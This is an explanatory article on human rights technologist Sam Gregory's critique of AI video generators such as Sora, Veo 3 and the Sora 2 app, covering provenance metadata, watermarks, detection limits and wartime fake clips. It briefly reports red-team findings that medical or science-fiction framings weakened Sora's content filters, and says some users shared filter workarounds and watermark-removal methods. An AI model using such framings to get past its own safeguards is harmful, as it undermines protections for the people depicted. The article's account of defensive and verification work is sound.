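# Sam Gregory's response to realistic AI video generators, from OpenAI's Sora onward

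## Sam Gregory's position when Sora was first shown (2018 to February 2024)

Sam Gregory is a human rights advocate and technologist who spent 25 years at WITNESS, an organisation that helps people use video as evidence of abuses. He was its executive director from 2023 until August 2026. Sora was a text-to-video generator, an AI system that produces video from a written prompt and often from a still image too. OpenAI previewed it in February 2024, released it to paying users that December and has since closed it. Gregory's criticism of Sora builds on a position on AI video that he had worked out well before the preview.

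WITNESS started by giving cameras to activists. By the time it announced Gregory as its executive director, it had partners in more than 100 countries, working on land rights, state violence and war crimes (*Introducing Sam Gregory, our new Executive Director*). *Do We Need a Right to Reality?*, by Gregory's colleagues Castellanos and Santos (2026), gives examples of what those partners film: a protest violently dispersed, a residential building shelled in war, a river poisoned by an oil spill. Such footage is of little use if nobody believes it. In early 2024, Gregory told the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute, that he had spent years helping people prove their videos were real, starting around the time of the Syrian civil war. They had to show when and where they had shot a video, and that nobody had tampered with it since. His interest in provenance (information about where a piece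 of media came from and how it was made or edited) came out of that work, some years before generative AI was a public issue.

### "Prepare, Don't Panic"

WITNESS began its programme on deepfakes, realistic AI fakes of people and events, in 2018 under the slogan "Prepare, Don't Panic". "Don't Panic" responded to headlines that year predicting that deepfakes would decide elections, which the tools of the day could not do. Gregory told the Carnegie Council that people were already using the scare to discredit journalists. "Prepare" meant building on the knowledge of journalists and human rights defenders, who had long seen true stories dismissed as fabricated. In his TED talk of November 2023, *When AI Can Fake Reality, Who Can You Trust?*, Gregory said that the big harm when he started on the subject in 2017 was falsified sexual images, and that it was still growing.

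By early 2024 he emphasized the first half of the slogan more, because he thought the threat had arrived. He still judged claims of AI fakery by what the tools could do at the time. He was ready to believe that AI had made a suspicious audio clip, but he thought it unlikely that AI had put a politician's face into footage of the previous day's riot.

The programme's most practical product is the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, a panel of media forensics experts that examines suspected fakes for journalists and human rights groups. WITNESS's *Our Work on AI* says WITNESS set it up because people on the front line had no access to forensic specialists, the available tools were unreliable, and their results were hard to interpret. According to the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), about 40 research and commercial experts in the pilot looked at dozens of clips and investigated six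 high-impact cases in depth.

Gregory described three of the cases in the TED talk, all involving audio that people had called fake. For a clip from Sudan, the experts used a model trained on more than a million examples of synthetic speech and found that the recording was almost certainly authentic. They could not determine whether a clip from West Africa was real, because it came from Twitter and had background noise. The third case was leaked audio of an Indian politician, who insisted that AI had produced it. The experts used almost an hour of samples to build a model of the politician's real voice and concluded that the recording was at least partly genuine.

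This pattern is called the liar's dividend, the advantage a wrongdoer gains when real evidence can be dismissed as AI-generated. In *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, his September 2023 testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Gregory called it the most common kind of incident in WITNESS's work on suspected deepfakes. This is good evidence that the tactic exists but weaker evidence of how common it is, because the sample is small and includes only cases that someone chose to refer.

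Shallowfakes are an older problem. They are real videos that have been lightly edited or given a false date, place or meaning, such as footage of one war posted as if it came from another. No test for AI will expose them, because they are made without it. WITNESS's *Synthetic Media, Generative AI and Deepfakes* (2023) recommends better tools for finding a video's original context, such as easy reverse video search.

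### Provenance, watermarks and detection

Gregory complained to the senators that people used "watermarking" to mean three different things: visible marks, invisible marks and signed metadata. Much of the later argument over Sora depends on the differences between them.

C2PA metadata is cryptographically signed data attached to a file that records how the file was made, including any use of AI. It follows an industry standard written by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). WITNESS is a member, and Gregory co-chaired the coalition's taskforce on threats and harms, according to Tech Policy Press' *Sam Gregory*. When a camera, an editing program or an AI generator saves a file, the software records what it did and computes a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anything in the picture or sound changes. It then signs the record and the hash with a secret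 key. An editing program used later can add its own signed entry. A viewer's software checks the signature against the signer's public certificate and computes the hash again to see whether it matches. If either check fails, someone has altered the file or the record since the signing.

The metadata is attached to the picture but is not part of it, so a screen recording loses it. The standard allows software to reconnect a stripped file with its record, but only if someone has kept the record and the software can recognise the clip.

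A visible watermark is a mark in the picture that tells viewers a clip is AI-generated. It is easy to understand but also easy to crop out or cover. An invisible watermark, such as Google's SynthID, is a signal hidden in the picture or sound that software can read but people cannot. In his House testimony of November 2023, *Advances in Deepfake Technology*, Gregory said invisible watermarks were becoming more resistant to cropping, filters, colour changes and compression. But he warned that one company's software might not recognise another company's mark, and that users of open-source models could often remove the watermark by deleting the line of code that adds it. He cited an estimate that people had already made more than 11 billion images with models from three open-source repositories. He thought research at Meta on building the mark into the model itself looked promising. He concluded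 that any workable system would need signed metadata together with visible or invisible marks.

Detection means analyzing a finished file of unknown origin for signs of AI generation. A typical detector is an AI model trained on many real and synthetic examples to find statistical differences between them. It gives each new file a score. In the TED talk, Gregory asked what a journalist should make of a score such as 0.76 without knowing whether the tool works on that kind of fake. Many detectors handle only one method of generation and do poorly on low-quality social media clips. One detector he tried correctly flagged the well-known AI image of the Pope in a puffer jacket but classified an Easter bunny he had generated for his children as human-made.

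He told the House that even a combination of techniques was unlikely to exceed 85 to 90% accuracy at scale (in the TED talk he put the best case at 85 to 95%). If a newsroom ran 1,000 clips, 20 of them fake, through a detector that was right 90% of the time on both real and fake clips, it would catch 18 of the fakes but wrongly flag 98 genuine videos. Anyone who wanted that genuine footage dismissed could cite the false alarms, and Gregory reported that public use of online detectors had already increased doubt about real material. Giving everyone access to a detector would also let people making fakes adjust their methods until they passed. He therefore wanted detection tools, and training in their use, for journalists, election officials and human rights defenders around the world, and called their lack of access a "detection equity" gap.

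### What Gregory asked for in 2023

Gregory's separate proposals rest on a broader one, that responsibility should be spread along what he called a pipeline. It runs from those who build the underlying models, through the companies that sell tools based on them, to the people who create synthetic media, the platforms and publishers that distribute it, and finally the audience. One reason is practical, since a mark is useful only if the model's maker applies it and the platform doesn't ignore it. Another is his experience with social media. Gregory told the TED audience that he had spent much of the past 15 years fighting a "rearguard action" against its failures. He wanted governments to guarantee transparency, accountability and liability along the whole pipeline.

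Gregory gave the Senate subcommittee five recommendations:

- Consult the communities that AI affects when designing watermarking, provenance and disclosure, and also in the documentation, outside auditing, pre-release testing and human rights monitoring of AI systems in general.
- Promote standard ways of disclosing that AI made a piece of content, and keep provenance for all other media voluntary.
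- Prohibit the inclusion of personal data by default in any such system.
- Pass a comprehensive data privacy law, and give people a way to keep their data out of training sets.
- Fund detection tools that people can use in the United States and abroad, and consumer tools that display provenance.

Two months later, before the House subcommittee, Gregory instead put first a targeted law against synthetic sexual images made without consent. He also raised rights over a person's likeness (a recognisable face, body or voice) and wanted them to allow satire. His position on compulsory labelling narrowed slightly between the two hearings. In September he accepted that the law might require disclosure of AI generation "in certain cases"; in November he limited this to "certain very specific cases".

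Gregory said in all three places that provenance should reveal how someone made a video and never who made it, the demand that most distinguishes him from a general advocate of labelling. He had in mind citizen journalists under repressive governments, satirists, and survivors of domestic violence, whom "real name" rules on social media had already put at risk. In *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, Masnick (2026) retells a hypothetical case from a later WITNESS report to show how a person's identity could leak. A documentary filmmaker installs C2PA-enabled software, enters her name, email address and country as the setup requires, and later wants to pass footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters anonymously.

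The drawback of this protection is that a record with no name in it will not lead investigators to the person behind a malicious fake. In the Carnegie Council interview, Gregory proposed looking for repeat offenders and the tools they use, as people who study influence campaigns already do.

Gregory was equally firm that a credential does not prove that content is true. A state broadcaster can attach flawless metadata to propaganda, while a citizen journalist may have good reasons to attach none. The system makes matters worse if audiences learn to trust the broadcaster and doubt the journalist.

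Gregory also did not want viewers to have to spot fakes by eye. He cited studies in which people failed to recognise synthetic faces and cloned voices. He discouraged the usual advice to look for visual flaws, because those flaws were disappearing. Early deepfakes did not blink, but later ones did, and six-fingered hands were becoming rarer in AI images. He also thought "AI or not?" was a poor question, since he expected most media to contain some AI soon, and he preferred to show people the "recipe" of how something was made.

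Gregory told the Carnegie Council that provenance systems would probably not be in wide use for most of 2024's elections, and he worried that AI companies and platforms had cut the staff who dealt with harms around the world. He considered providing detection for the front line one of the easier problems, because it mostly required money.

### OpenAI previews Sora

Gregory was cautious about how soon realistic AI video would arrive. In November 2023 he told the House that most people without significant resources or skill still could not make a convincing video of a complex scene, and that video would "eventually" follow audio and images. In the Carnegie Council interview he said of realistic video from a text sentence, "We are not there yet", though he expected video to improve during the year. The interview is listed on the Carnegie Council's *Sam Gregory* page under 21 February 2024, six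 days after Sora's debut. However, he speaks of Bangladesh's election as having taken place the week before, so the conversation took place in January, before Sora was shown.

OpenAI announced Sora, a model that could turn a text prompt into a video of up to a minute, on 15 February 2024. The videos could include several characters, camera movement and a detailed background. Sora could also animate a still image or extend an existing video. It makes a video by starting from what looks like static and removing the noise over many steps, so the user needs no source footage. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had flaws. For example, a person might bite a cookie and leave no bite mark.

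Specialists had not expected this so soon. Jeong Joon Park, who develops 3D generative models at the University of Michigan, had thought seven months earlier that photorealistic video from text alone was far off. In Scientific American's *Everything to Know About OpenAI’s New Text-to-Video Generator, Sora*, he said the quality "completely exceeded" his expectations. Gregory's description of what ordinary people could do still held, because OpenAI gave access to Sora only to some visual artists, designers and filmmakers, and to testers for red-teaming. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave in order to find its weaknesses before release.

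OpenAI also said it was building a classifier to recognise Sora's videos and planned to add C2PA metadata if it put the model into a product. One filter would reject prompts that broke OpenAI's rules, for example by asking for extreme violence, sexual content, hateful imagery or a celebrity's likeness. Another would check every frame of a finished video before the user saw it.

OpenAI's announcement partly matched Gregory's 2023 list. The metadata was what he had asked for, at least from the company at the start of the pipeline. But OpenAI did not say whether journalists or human rights groups would have access to the classifier, and its example of a protected likeness was a celebrity's, while many of the people Gregory worried about were private citizens. The announcement did not mention a visible or invisible watermark.

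Siwei Lyu, a digital forensics expert at the University at Buffalo, told Scientific American that the existing detectors his group tried on Sora's clips did only slightly better than chance. As Gregory had told Congress, detection tools do not carry over to new methods of generation. Lyu and Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, thought OpenAI's precautions were important but insufficient, since every safety feature has a workaround. Irene Pasquetto, who studies misinformation at the University of Maryland, warned that overstating Sora's dangers feeds the hype around AI, and pointed out that a real recording with a wrong caption can already start a conspiracy theory. Gregory had argued much the same about deepfakes in 2018.

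OpenAI had promised metadata for a product that did not yet exist. OpenAI released the product in December 2024, and Gregory published his assessment, *OpenAI's Sora Is Here*, that same week.

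## Sora's public launch and the first AI videos with sound (December 2024 to September 2025)

OpenAI released Sora in the second week of December 2024. It made clips of up to 20 seconds, a third of the length OpenAI had previewed in February. OpenAI also published a system card, a developer's account of a model's risks, tests and safeguards. Gregory read the card and looked at early users' clips, then described four ways tools like Sora could undermine journalism and human rights work.

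### Gregory's four concerns and OpenAI's safeguards

Gregory's first concern was that a fake does not have to get the details right. Shallowfakes already succeed when they fit what people assume, and an invented clip of police beating a protester could spread just as easily among people who expect the police to do that. Sora handled human movement poorly, and Gregory doubted it could make very believable protest footage yet, but he warned that "this is the worst such technology will ever be".

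OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) also uses the example of a protest scene, which could be legitimate creative work, or disinformation if someone presented it as a real current event. OpenAI thought it was neither practical nor advisable to prevent every video that might mislead in some context. It therefore prohibited deceptive use rather than the scenes themselves, and relied on user reports, automated monitoring and human review to catch violations. This is a reasonable choice for a tool meant for filmmakers, but someone may add the false caption on another platform, where OpenAI's moderators have no control.

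The second concern was loss of context. Investigators judge footage partly by who shot it, where it first appeared and what happened before and after. They also look for other recordings of the event and run single frames through a reverse image search, a tool that Gregory noted had no equivalent for audio. Sora could interfere with this work because it could generate video that starts from a still image. If someone gave it a genuine photograph of a hospital and asked for smoke to pour from the windows, a reverse image search on the first frame would find the real photograph, which could make the video look more credible.

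OpenAI responded mainly with provenance measures. It attached C2PA metadata to every video, added a moving visible watermark by default, and built a reverse video search so its own investigators could check whether Sora had made a clip. But it let paying users download videos without the visible watermark, because artists in the early tests had found that the mark got in the way of their work. A journalist who received a screen recording of such a video would have no watermark, metadata or access to the search tool. OpenAI said it was interested in testing the tool with NGOs and research organisations.

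Third, Gregory argued that the safeguards did not protect all real people equally. Most users could not upload pictures of people at launch, but OpenAI had allowed a small group to do so and seemed likely to let more users join them. The Deepfakes Rapid Response Force had learned that fakes also target private individuals and minor public figures, who are not prominent enough for a developer to tag for protection. He added that there was no broad agreement on whether realistic satire of real people was acceptable.

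The card describes some protection for people who are not famous. OpenAI removed public figures' names from prompts, and expected its automatic rewriting of prompts to make Sora less likely to depict a private individual whom a user had named. But a model is unlikely to produce an obscure person's likeness from a name alone. An uploaded photograph is the greater danger to that person, so the limit on uploads mattered most. OpenAI said it would adjust that limit as it learned more.

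The fourth concern was deceptive style. Viewers treat shaky handheld footage as a sign that an ordinary witness filmed it, and WITNESS had already raised this with OpenAI. OpenAI had classifiers to flag visual styles and filters that could make a video misleading, but only for elections. In a test on about 500 synthetic prompts, its filter for deceptive election content caught 98% of the deceptive ones, and 89% of the prompts it flagged were deceptive. These results were good, but the test did not measure how Sora would handle a request for grainy footage of a coup or an air strike.

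### His verdict on the safeguards

Gregory called the metadata and the search tool "an important start" but incomplete. He was less satisfied with the red-teaming, which he said had focused on prohibited content and paid less attention to videos that confuse or change context.

The card largely supports him. External testers in nine countries tried more than 15,000 generations for OpenAI between September and December 2024. They found that medical or science-fiction settings weakened the safeguards against sexual content. They also took the most worrying video from one attempt and used it as the starting point for something worse. Their tests covered disinformation too, but testing whether Sora refuses a forbidden request is little help in judging whether a permitted video could pass as news.

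Gregory also noted that OpenAI had not invited WITNESS to take part. The card credits 20 individual testers and one company, Scale AI, but no human rights organisation. Some of the individuals may have had relevant experience, but WITNESS had an unusual resource to offer, a file of suspected fakes that journalists had encountered in their work.

In the essay, Gregory expected AI video to become more realistic, longer and more widely available, and he doubted that the restriction on depicting real people would last. By May 2025, Google had made the first forecast look right. His doubt about the restriction proved correct in autumn 2025, when OpenAI launched a new Sora app with a feature for putting people's likenesses into videos.

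### Veo 3 adds sound

Google announced Veo 3, its text-to-video generator, on 20 May 2025. It could produce street noise, birdsong and dialogue along with the picture, and match speech to lip movements, according to Collins (2025), in *Fuel your creativity with new generative media models and tools*. Sora had no sound at the time, as The Decoder's *Google shows AI filmmaking tool, XR glasses and launches $250 Gemini subscription* noted. At first, only business customers and US subscribers to Google's Ultra plan could use Veo 3.

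Gregory discussed the change at the AI for Good summit in July, in a session that Digital Watch's *Deepfakes for good or bad?* (2025) transcribed. A traditional deepfake makes a real person appear to say something they didn't. With Veo 3, he said, a user could fake the whole scene, with sound and picture in sync. He illustrated the progress with the well-known series of AI videos of Will Smith eating spaghetti, which had gone from crude to realistic in two years.

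Google put its invisible SynthID watermark in everything Veo 3 made. As Collins explained, it also launched a portal that day where people could upload a file and check for the watermark. This went further than OpenAI's search tool, which only OpenAI's staff could use. But the portal detects only SynthID, so a negative result does not rule out that another company's generator made the file.

In the session that Digital Watch transcribed, Gregory said that political deepfakes were steadily increasing but were not destabilising elections, and that sexual images of women made without their consent were still the most widespread harm. He expected that 99% of the time people would not need to care that AI had made something. Provenance could help them set the harmless material aside and look more closely at the rest.

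He also gave an example of how real and synthetic material mix. Genuine footage showed someone dressed as Pikachu running through a protest. Other people then made AI images of the scene, some with Batman and the Joker added, and someone turned an image into an AI video. A viewer who remembered the real event could easily accept the fake video too.

### The Evin prison clip

Israel and Iran had fought a twelve-day war the month before, from 13 to 24 June. Gregory and Mahsa Alimardani, an associate director at WITNESS, wrote about it in *Iran-Israel AI War Propaganda Is a Warning to the World* (Alimardani and Gregory, 2025). They reported that supporters of Israel shared synthetic videos of pro-Israel protests in Tehran. Supporters of Iran shared AI videos of missiles hitting Tel Aviv, some of which still carried Veo watermarks. Iranian state television broadcast AI images of Israeli jets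 that Iran had supposedly shot down.

The two authors called the pace of this material unprecedented. They gave examples but no counts, so their comparison with the wars in Ukraine and Gaza rests on their own experience monitoring conflicts.

Their main example is a clip of Evin prison in Tehran, where Iran holds many political prisoners. Israel bombed the prison on 23 June. That day Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Saar, posted a six-second, black-and-white video of an explosion at the gates that looked like security camera footage. According to DW's *Fact check* (2025), the New York Times, the BBC and the German broadcaster ARD all used or referred to the video, and later deleted the footage and added disclaimers.

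DW's fact-checkers compared the video with a 2023 photograph of the entrance. Both showed the same missing tiles on the left and the same bare shrubs in the lower right corner. Pictures of the actual damage in June showed bushes in full leaf. CBS News reported that the sign above the door was wrong and that the explosion had inconsistencies. Alimardani and Gregory traced the image of the gates to a 2021 article. The sources therefore disagree about which picture the maker used, but they agree that it was an old one. The Deepfakes Rapid Response Force also concluded that the clip was probably AI-generated.

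Hany Farid, the forensics expert who had commented on Sora's preview, reached much the same conclusion. He said heavy compression made the file difficult to analyse, but thought it more likely that someone had given the old photograph to an image-to-video generator. He did not name the generator, so nothing connects the clip to Sora. But the clip combined three things Gregory had warned about in December: it fitted an event that people knew was happening, extended a real image forward in time, and imitated a style that viewers trust.

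The shrubs and the old photograph were stronger evidence than a detector's score would have been, because anyone could check them. Confirming that Israel had struck the prison did not expose the fake, because the clip misrepresented what kind of attack it was. Alimardani and Gregory contrasted the clip's clean, precise explosion with the real strike, which killed or injured prisoners, visiting relatives and people living nearby. The Iranian authorities said the strike killed 80 people.

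Later evidence suggests that somebody had prepared the clip in advance. Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues (2025) established in *We Say You Want a Revolution* that an X account posted it at 12:05 p.m. Tehran time, while the strikes were reportedly still going on. The first genuine video of the aftermath they could find on X appeared a minute later. The account belonged to a covert network of more than 50 profiles, which soon began urging people in Tehran to go to the prison and free the inmates. The researchers judged that an Israeli government agency, or a contractor working closely with one, most likely ran the network.

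Most of these appeals got almost no response, but one that included a second, professionally edited video reached 46,000 views. The fake was much more successful with news organisations than with the Iranians it was apparently meant to mobilise.

### The Borhan Street clip

The second case is less clear. Israel struck Borhan Street, in the Tajrish area of Tehran, on 15 June. Iranian state media circulated a video of a bombed six-storey apartment building, wrecked cars and burst water pipes. Viewers soon questioned the video, though the strike, its location and the civilian casualties were not in doubt.

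Some of the Force's detection tools found evidence of generative AI, according to Alimardani and Gregory, and its experts pointed to physical inconsistencies in the scene. BBC Verify and Farid found no conclusive signs of fakery. The video was a recording of a security camera's screen, so it lacked the original file's metadata.

Even the date of the clip's release is unclear. Alimardani and Gregory wrote that state media circulated it on the day of the strike. But it is probably the Tajrish security footage, which state television aired on 3 July, according to The New Arab's *Iran says video of Tehran strike proves Israeli 'war crime'* (2025). Such a delay would not prove much, because Iranian outlets were still releasing videos of Israeli strikes after the war, as Ynet's *Cars in Quds Square flew into the air* reported.

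Either the clip is genuine and the Force's experts helped cast doubt on real evidence of an attack that killed civilians, or it is fake and BBC Verify and Farid failed to find the proof. Gregory usually emphasizes lack of access, but that was not the problem here, since these analysts were among the best equipped available. More detectors would not necessarily have helped either, because the existing ones already disagreed.

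The case also shows why it is hard to prove that a genuine video is authentic. An analyst can prove manipulation by finding one convincing trace, but finding none proves little, because the tools may have missed something. The Force had faced this problem before, when a vice-presidential candidate in Ghana dismissed a video of his own speech as a deepfake. *TRIED* (anlen and Wojciak, 2025) reports that the Force's experts confirmed the video was authentic but struggled to prove this to others.

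### TRIED, WITNESS's framework for detection tools

TRIED stands for "Truly Innovative and Effective AI Detection". Two of Gregory's colleagues at WITNESS, shirin anlen (who writes the name in lower case) and Zuzanna Wojciak, published it in April 2025, two months before the war. Gregory commented on drafts and later recommended it in the article with Alimardani. anlen and Wojciak start from the complaint that developers usually judge detectors by accuracy and speed, often on clean files, while journalists get compressed clips from messaging apps. They propose six requirements, most of them based on the Force's cases:

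- **Cope with real conditions.** A video that supposedly showed the Philippine president taking cocaine was of such poor quality that detection tools were useless.
- **Explain the result.** Besides giving a score, a tool should point to the suspicious moment or region, and state what it cannot analyse.
- **Be accessible.** One voice detector required users to know the programming language Python. Others are expensive or need a fast internet connection.
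- **Be fair.** Dark skin and heavy compression hindered analysis of a video of a Ghanaian politician. The datasets behind popular detectors consisted largely of white faces.
- **Stay current.** Developers should update their tools regularly, and withdraw those they no longer maintain.
- **Fit into wider verification.** Human experts caught a detector's false alarm about a recording of Ghana's president before an election.

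These requirements can conflict. A detailed explanation of how a detector works also helps people trying to evade it, so anlen and Wojciak recommend publishing its general purpose and the types of media it was trained on, but not its source code or the exact patterns it looks for. Explanations can also make false claims look credible. Tech Policy Press' *How AI Content Detection Is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* describes how people in the 2026 war used "heatmaps", images that supposedly mark manipulated areas, to discredit authentic photographs.

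TRIED includes a checklist with a maximum score of 177. A developer gets three points for each "yes", two for a justified "to do" and one for a justified "no". An unjustified "to do" or "no" gets nothing. This rewards openness about a tool's weaknesses. But developers score themselves, and most of the questions concern how they built and tested the tool, so a detector could score well and still be wrong too often.

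In July 2025, Microsoft, Northwestern University and WITNESS released a set of more than 50,000 audio, image and video items for testing the accuracy of AI detectors. *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics* (2025) argues for a modest number of samples from as many generators as possible, rather than millions from a few. Such a test can show how often a detector fails on clips of known origin, which would at least help analysts decide how much weight to give each tool when they examine a clip like Borhan Street.

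In *NIST's AI Standards “Zero Drafts” Pilot Project* (May 2025), WITNESS urged the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to build frameworks such as the group's own TRIED into its standards for detecting AI content.

### Should provenance data include identity?

Because detection is so uncertain, Gregory wanted to rely more on provenance data, which made it more important to decide what that data should contain. He had told Congress in 2023 that it should record how people made a video, never who made it. In the 2025 article, Alimardani and Gregory applied this principle to Iran, where the state already punishes speech and cuts off the internet during protests. If an AI tool wrote its user's identity into each file, the authorities could trace a satirical video to the person who made it.

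The two authors acknowledged that identity data "might help catch malicious actors", but thought the danger to dissidents, satirists and ordinary citizens outweighed that benefit.

The Evin clip supports their judgement, at least for state propaganda. The people behind it used stolen profile pictures and gave no identifying details, so they probably would not have left their names in the file. Fittarelli and colleagues instead linked the accounts by their behaviour. The accounts posted at the same hours, used the same uncommon way of accessing X and shared identical strings of hashtags. Gregory had suggested a similar approach in early 2024 for finding repeat offenders. However, Fittarelli's team could not identify the agency or any individual, and they described their attribution only as the most likely explanation.

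The case for putting identity data in a file is stronger when offenders are less careful. A teenager who makes a sexual image of a classmate may not know how to remove metadata, and a name in the file could help the victim. But the company that runs the generator can instead keep account records and disclose them under a court order. Investigators could then pursue an offender without revealing every user's identity to anyone who opens a file. A dissident's protection would depend on whether the company resisted demands from a repressive government.

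## The Sora 2 app: Gregory's warnings, demands and verdict (October to December 2025)

OpenAI released its second video model, Sora 2, on 30 September 2025, with an iPhone app called Sora. The model handled physical movement better than its predecessor and produced speech and sound effects with the picture, as Google's Veo 3 had done since May. The app was a social network where people scrolled through short AI videos, remixed them and posted their own. Although newcomers needed an invitation at first, people downloaded the app a million times in five days, according to *OpenAI's Sora* (Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2025), an analysis for NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online.

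The app's most popular feature, the cameo, let users put a real person's likeness into a video. People who recorded a cameo could keep it private, share it with friends or open it to everyone. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, the developers said they had started on the app around 4 July, less than three months before its release. They had not expected much from cameos, but within days of adding them, staff were making almost nothing else. By the time of the interview, users were generating nearly seven million videos a day.

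OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) promised that every video would carry C2PA metadata and, at launch, a visible watermark. OpenAI would also keep internal tools to trace clips back to Sora. Cameo owners could withdraw permission at any time and delete any video that showed them. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the app blocked videos of public figures and other real people who had not consented through a cameo. But Indicator, a publication on digital deception, reported that early users could still make videos of dead celebrities and historical figures such as Martin Luther King Jr. OpenAI banned King's likeness about two weeks after the launch, when his family complained.

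Gregory had criticised the red-teaming of the first Sora for concentrating on prohibited content, and OpenAI's tests of Sora 2 had much the same focus. In the Sora 2 system card, OpenAI reported that its filters blocked between 95% and 99.7% of unsafe outputs in categories such as sexual content, violence and political persuasion, but it gave no result for invented news events. It acknowledged that classifiers cannot easily recognise deception that depends on context, and said its provenance measures would help with that. Sora 2's protection against fake footage of news events therefore depended heavily on watermarks and metadata surviving outside the app.

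### Why Gregory objected to the app

Gregory first reacted on LinkedIn, saying that OpenAI had released Sora 2 with "a chilling casualness", as Deepfake Watch's *OpenAI Doubles Down On Deepfake Slop Arms Race* reported. He gave his full argument that autumn in an essay for Transformer, *Sora is here. The window to save visual truth is closing*, and in a November podcast interview, Computer Says Maybe's *Straight to Video*.

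Gregory told the podcast's host, Alix Dunn, that the model was "just another iteration". The app worried him more because it normalised taking someone's likeness until that person complained, and faking events as a joke. He blamed this on competition for the number one place in the app charts.

He did not object to AI video as such. Many of his colleagues were considering how it could make video more accessible, tell personal stories, or depict a human rights violation where no camera could go. A reconstruction of a violation can look like real footage, just as a fake can, so viewers need to know that it is a reconstruction.

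Katie Notopoulos, a Business Insider journalist, opened her cameo to everyone as an experiment, and strangers made around a hundred videos with it, she said in WBUR's *Can we even trust videos anymore?* (2025). Some were fetish videos that didn't break the app's ban on explicit sexual content. She had given permission, but the setting let her choose only who could use her face, not what they did with it.

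Although the app made it easy to take someone's likeness, not all users accepted this as normal. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025) found that many Sora users discouraged the misuse of real people's images, but others shared ways around the filters.

### Video as an "epistemic backstop"

In the podcast, Gregory borrowed the philosopher Regina Rini's term "epistemic backstop". People learn about most events from what others tell them. When accounts conflict, they "go to the tape", and the possibility that a tape exists gives witnesses a reason to be honest. If anyone can plausibly call a recording synthetic, it no longer settles the dispute, and witnesses have less reason to fear being contradicted.

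Gregory's own example shows that this backstop was never complete. In March 1991 George Holliday filmed Los Angeles police officers striking Rodney King more than 50 times after a traffic stop. At the trial, the defence went through the video shot by shot. The jury acquitted three of the four officers and could not agree on one charge against the fourth. Gregory concluded that a video also needs a public ready to see it and an institution willing to act on it. The lawyers in that case argued about what the footage meant, but AI video lets a defendant also argue that the event never happened.

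People in power used this argument before AI video was convincing. Gregory recalled that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, dismissed video of a chemical weapons attack in 2017 by saying that video was easy to falsify.

Gregory still did not want to leave viewers to spot fakes by eye. As a further reason, he told Dunn that people can only be sceptical about a small part of what they see, and that even specialists do not examine every clip as they scroll.

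Gregory called the result an "epistemic crisis" and said in a story carried by ArcaMax that Sora "makes plausible deniability impossible to overcome". He has better evidence that this can happen than of how much it has happened. In NPR's *Kiss reality goodbye* (2025), the researcher Messing said that few deepfakes had gained traction and that society "hasn't really decayed" because of them, though the quality of Sora's videos left him "speechless". Gregory also described fabricated evidence and deniable recordings as "a primary use case" for these tools. He was probably overstating, since users were making millions of videos a day and he acknowledged in the same essay that much of Sora's output was mundane or funny.

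### The one-third figure

Gregory wrote that in a third of WITNESS's recent cases, people had dismissed real content as AI-generated. He did not give the number of cases or the period they covered. As with WITNESS's earlier cases, somebody had chosen to refer these disputed recordings to specialists, so the figure does not measure how often people deny real video in general. It is not evidence of an increase either, because Gregory was already calling such denials the most common kind of incident in WITNESS's work on suspected deepfakes in 2023.

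It does show that false claims of fakery take up a good deal of the specialists' time. Some human rights groups had asked WITNESS to confirm evidence of atrocities before anyone challenged it. One case in the essay is a walkie-talkie recording of military leaders calling for attacks on civilians. Detection tools suggested it might be authentic, but they struggle with under-represented languages and unusual formats, so anyone the recording incriminates can still claim it is AI-generated.

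### Gregory's six points and OpenAI's reply

Gregory also made a six-point list of Sora's problems. Business & Human Rights Centre's *Generative AI companies face allegations of prioritising profits over effective rightsholder-oriented guardrails* quotes the list without a date or a link to the original post. In substance, he said:

1. OpenAI should explain how it is thinking about the gradual loss of trust in all visual evidence, as well as about individual misleading videos.
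2. Safeguards designed for OpenAI's own app fail when clips reach social platforms, messaging apps and the wider web, where metadata is lost and people remove watermarks.
3. C2PA metadata and watermarks are critical but currently ineffective. They are easy to remove, platforms use them inconsistently, and claims about their reliability are premature. Senior leaders have not invested enough in making them work.
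4. OpenAI has not supported frontline journalists and civil society groups, who need detection tools that work in real, under-resourced conditions.
5. Controls inside the app are not enough to protect likeness, because ordinary people have no practical way to find or challenge misuse across the web.
6. OpenAI launched Sora without preparing vulnerable communities around the world, who need media literacy and the ability to verify what they see.

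In the essay, Gregory asked for persistent watermarks and visible metadata. He wanted companies to stop AI videos from crowding authentic material out of people's feeds, and lawmakers in the European Union and California to require transparency. YouTube had just started alerting creators when someone used their likeness, and he wanted the same service for everyone, on every platform.

He also repeated his call for likeness rights that allow satire, and added that the law should require consent for commercial use. A consent rule limited to commercial use would miss many of the abuses that worried him, since people who put a stranger's face in a humiliating video often don't do it for money.

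On 4 December the Centre asked OpenAI about a narrower set of allegations from the news site 404 Media, which had reported on AI videos that dehumanised immigrants in fake immigration raids and on how easily people could hide Sora's watermark. OpenAI replied on 12 December in a statement that the Centre published in *OpenAI responds to concerns about Sora's alleged generation of dehumanising ICE raid* (2025). Parts of the statement are relevant to Gregory's list, although OpenAI was not responding to that list.

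OpenAI said that addressing deceptive content required "an ecosystem-wide effort", which is close to Gregory's second point but shifts part of the responsibility to other companies. On his third point, OpenAI listed its watermarks and metadata but did not address how easily people could remove them. It also mentioned its internal systems for recognising Sora videos, but journalists could not use them, so they did not help with his fourth point. In the passages the Centre quoted, OpenAI did not discuss collective harm, misuse of likeness on other platforms or preparing vulnerable communities. It gave WBUR almost the same statement that month.

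OpenAI's leaders had addressed collective harm elsewhere, arguing that gradual release prepares society. Bill Peebles, the head of the Sora team, told Sequoia Capital that OpenAI wanted to "co-evolve society with the technology" rather than drop "bombshells" on the world. In an interview quoted in The National's *Innovation or digital deception?* (2025), Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he expected a lot of fake video of people online and that "getting society inoculated to that probably has some value".

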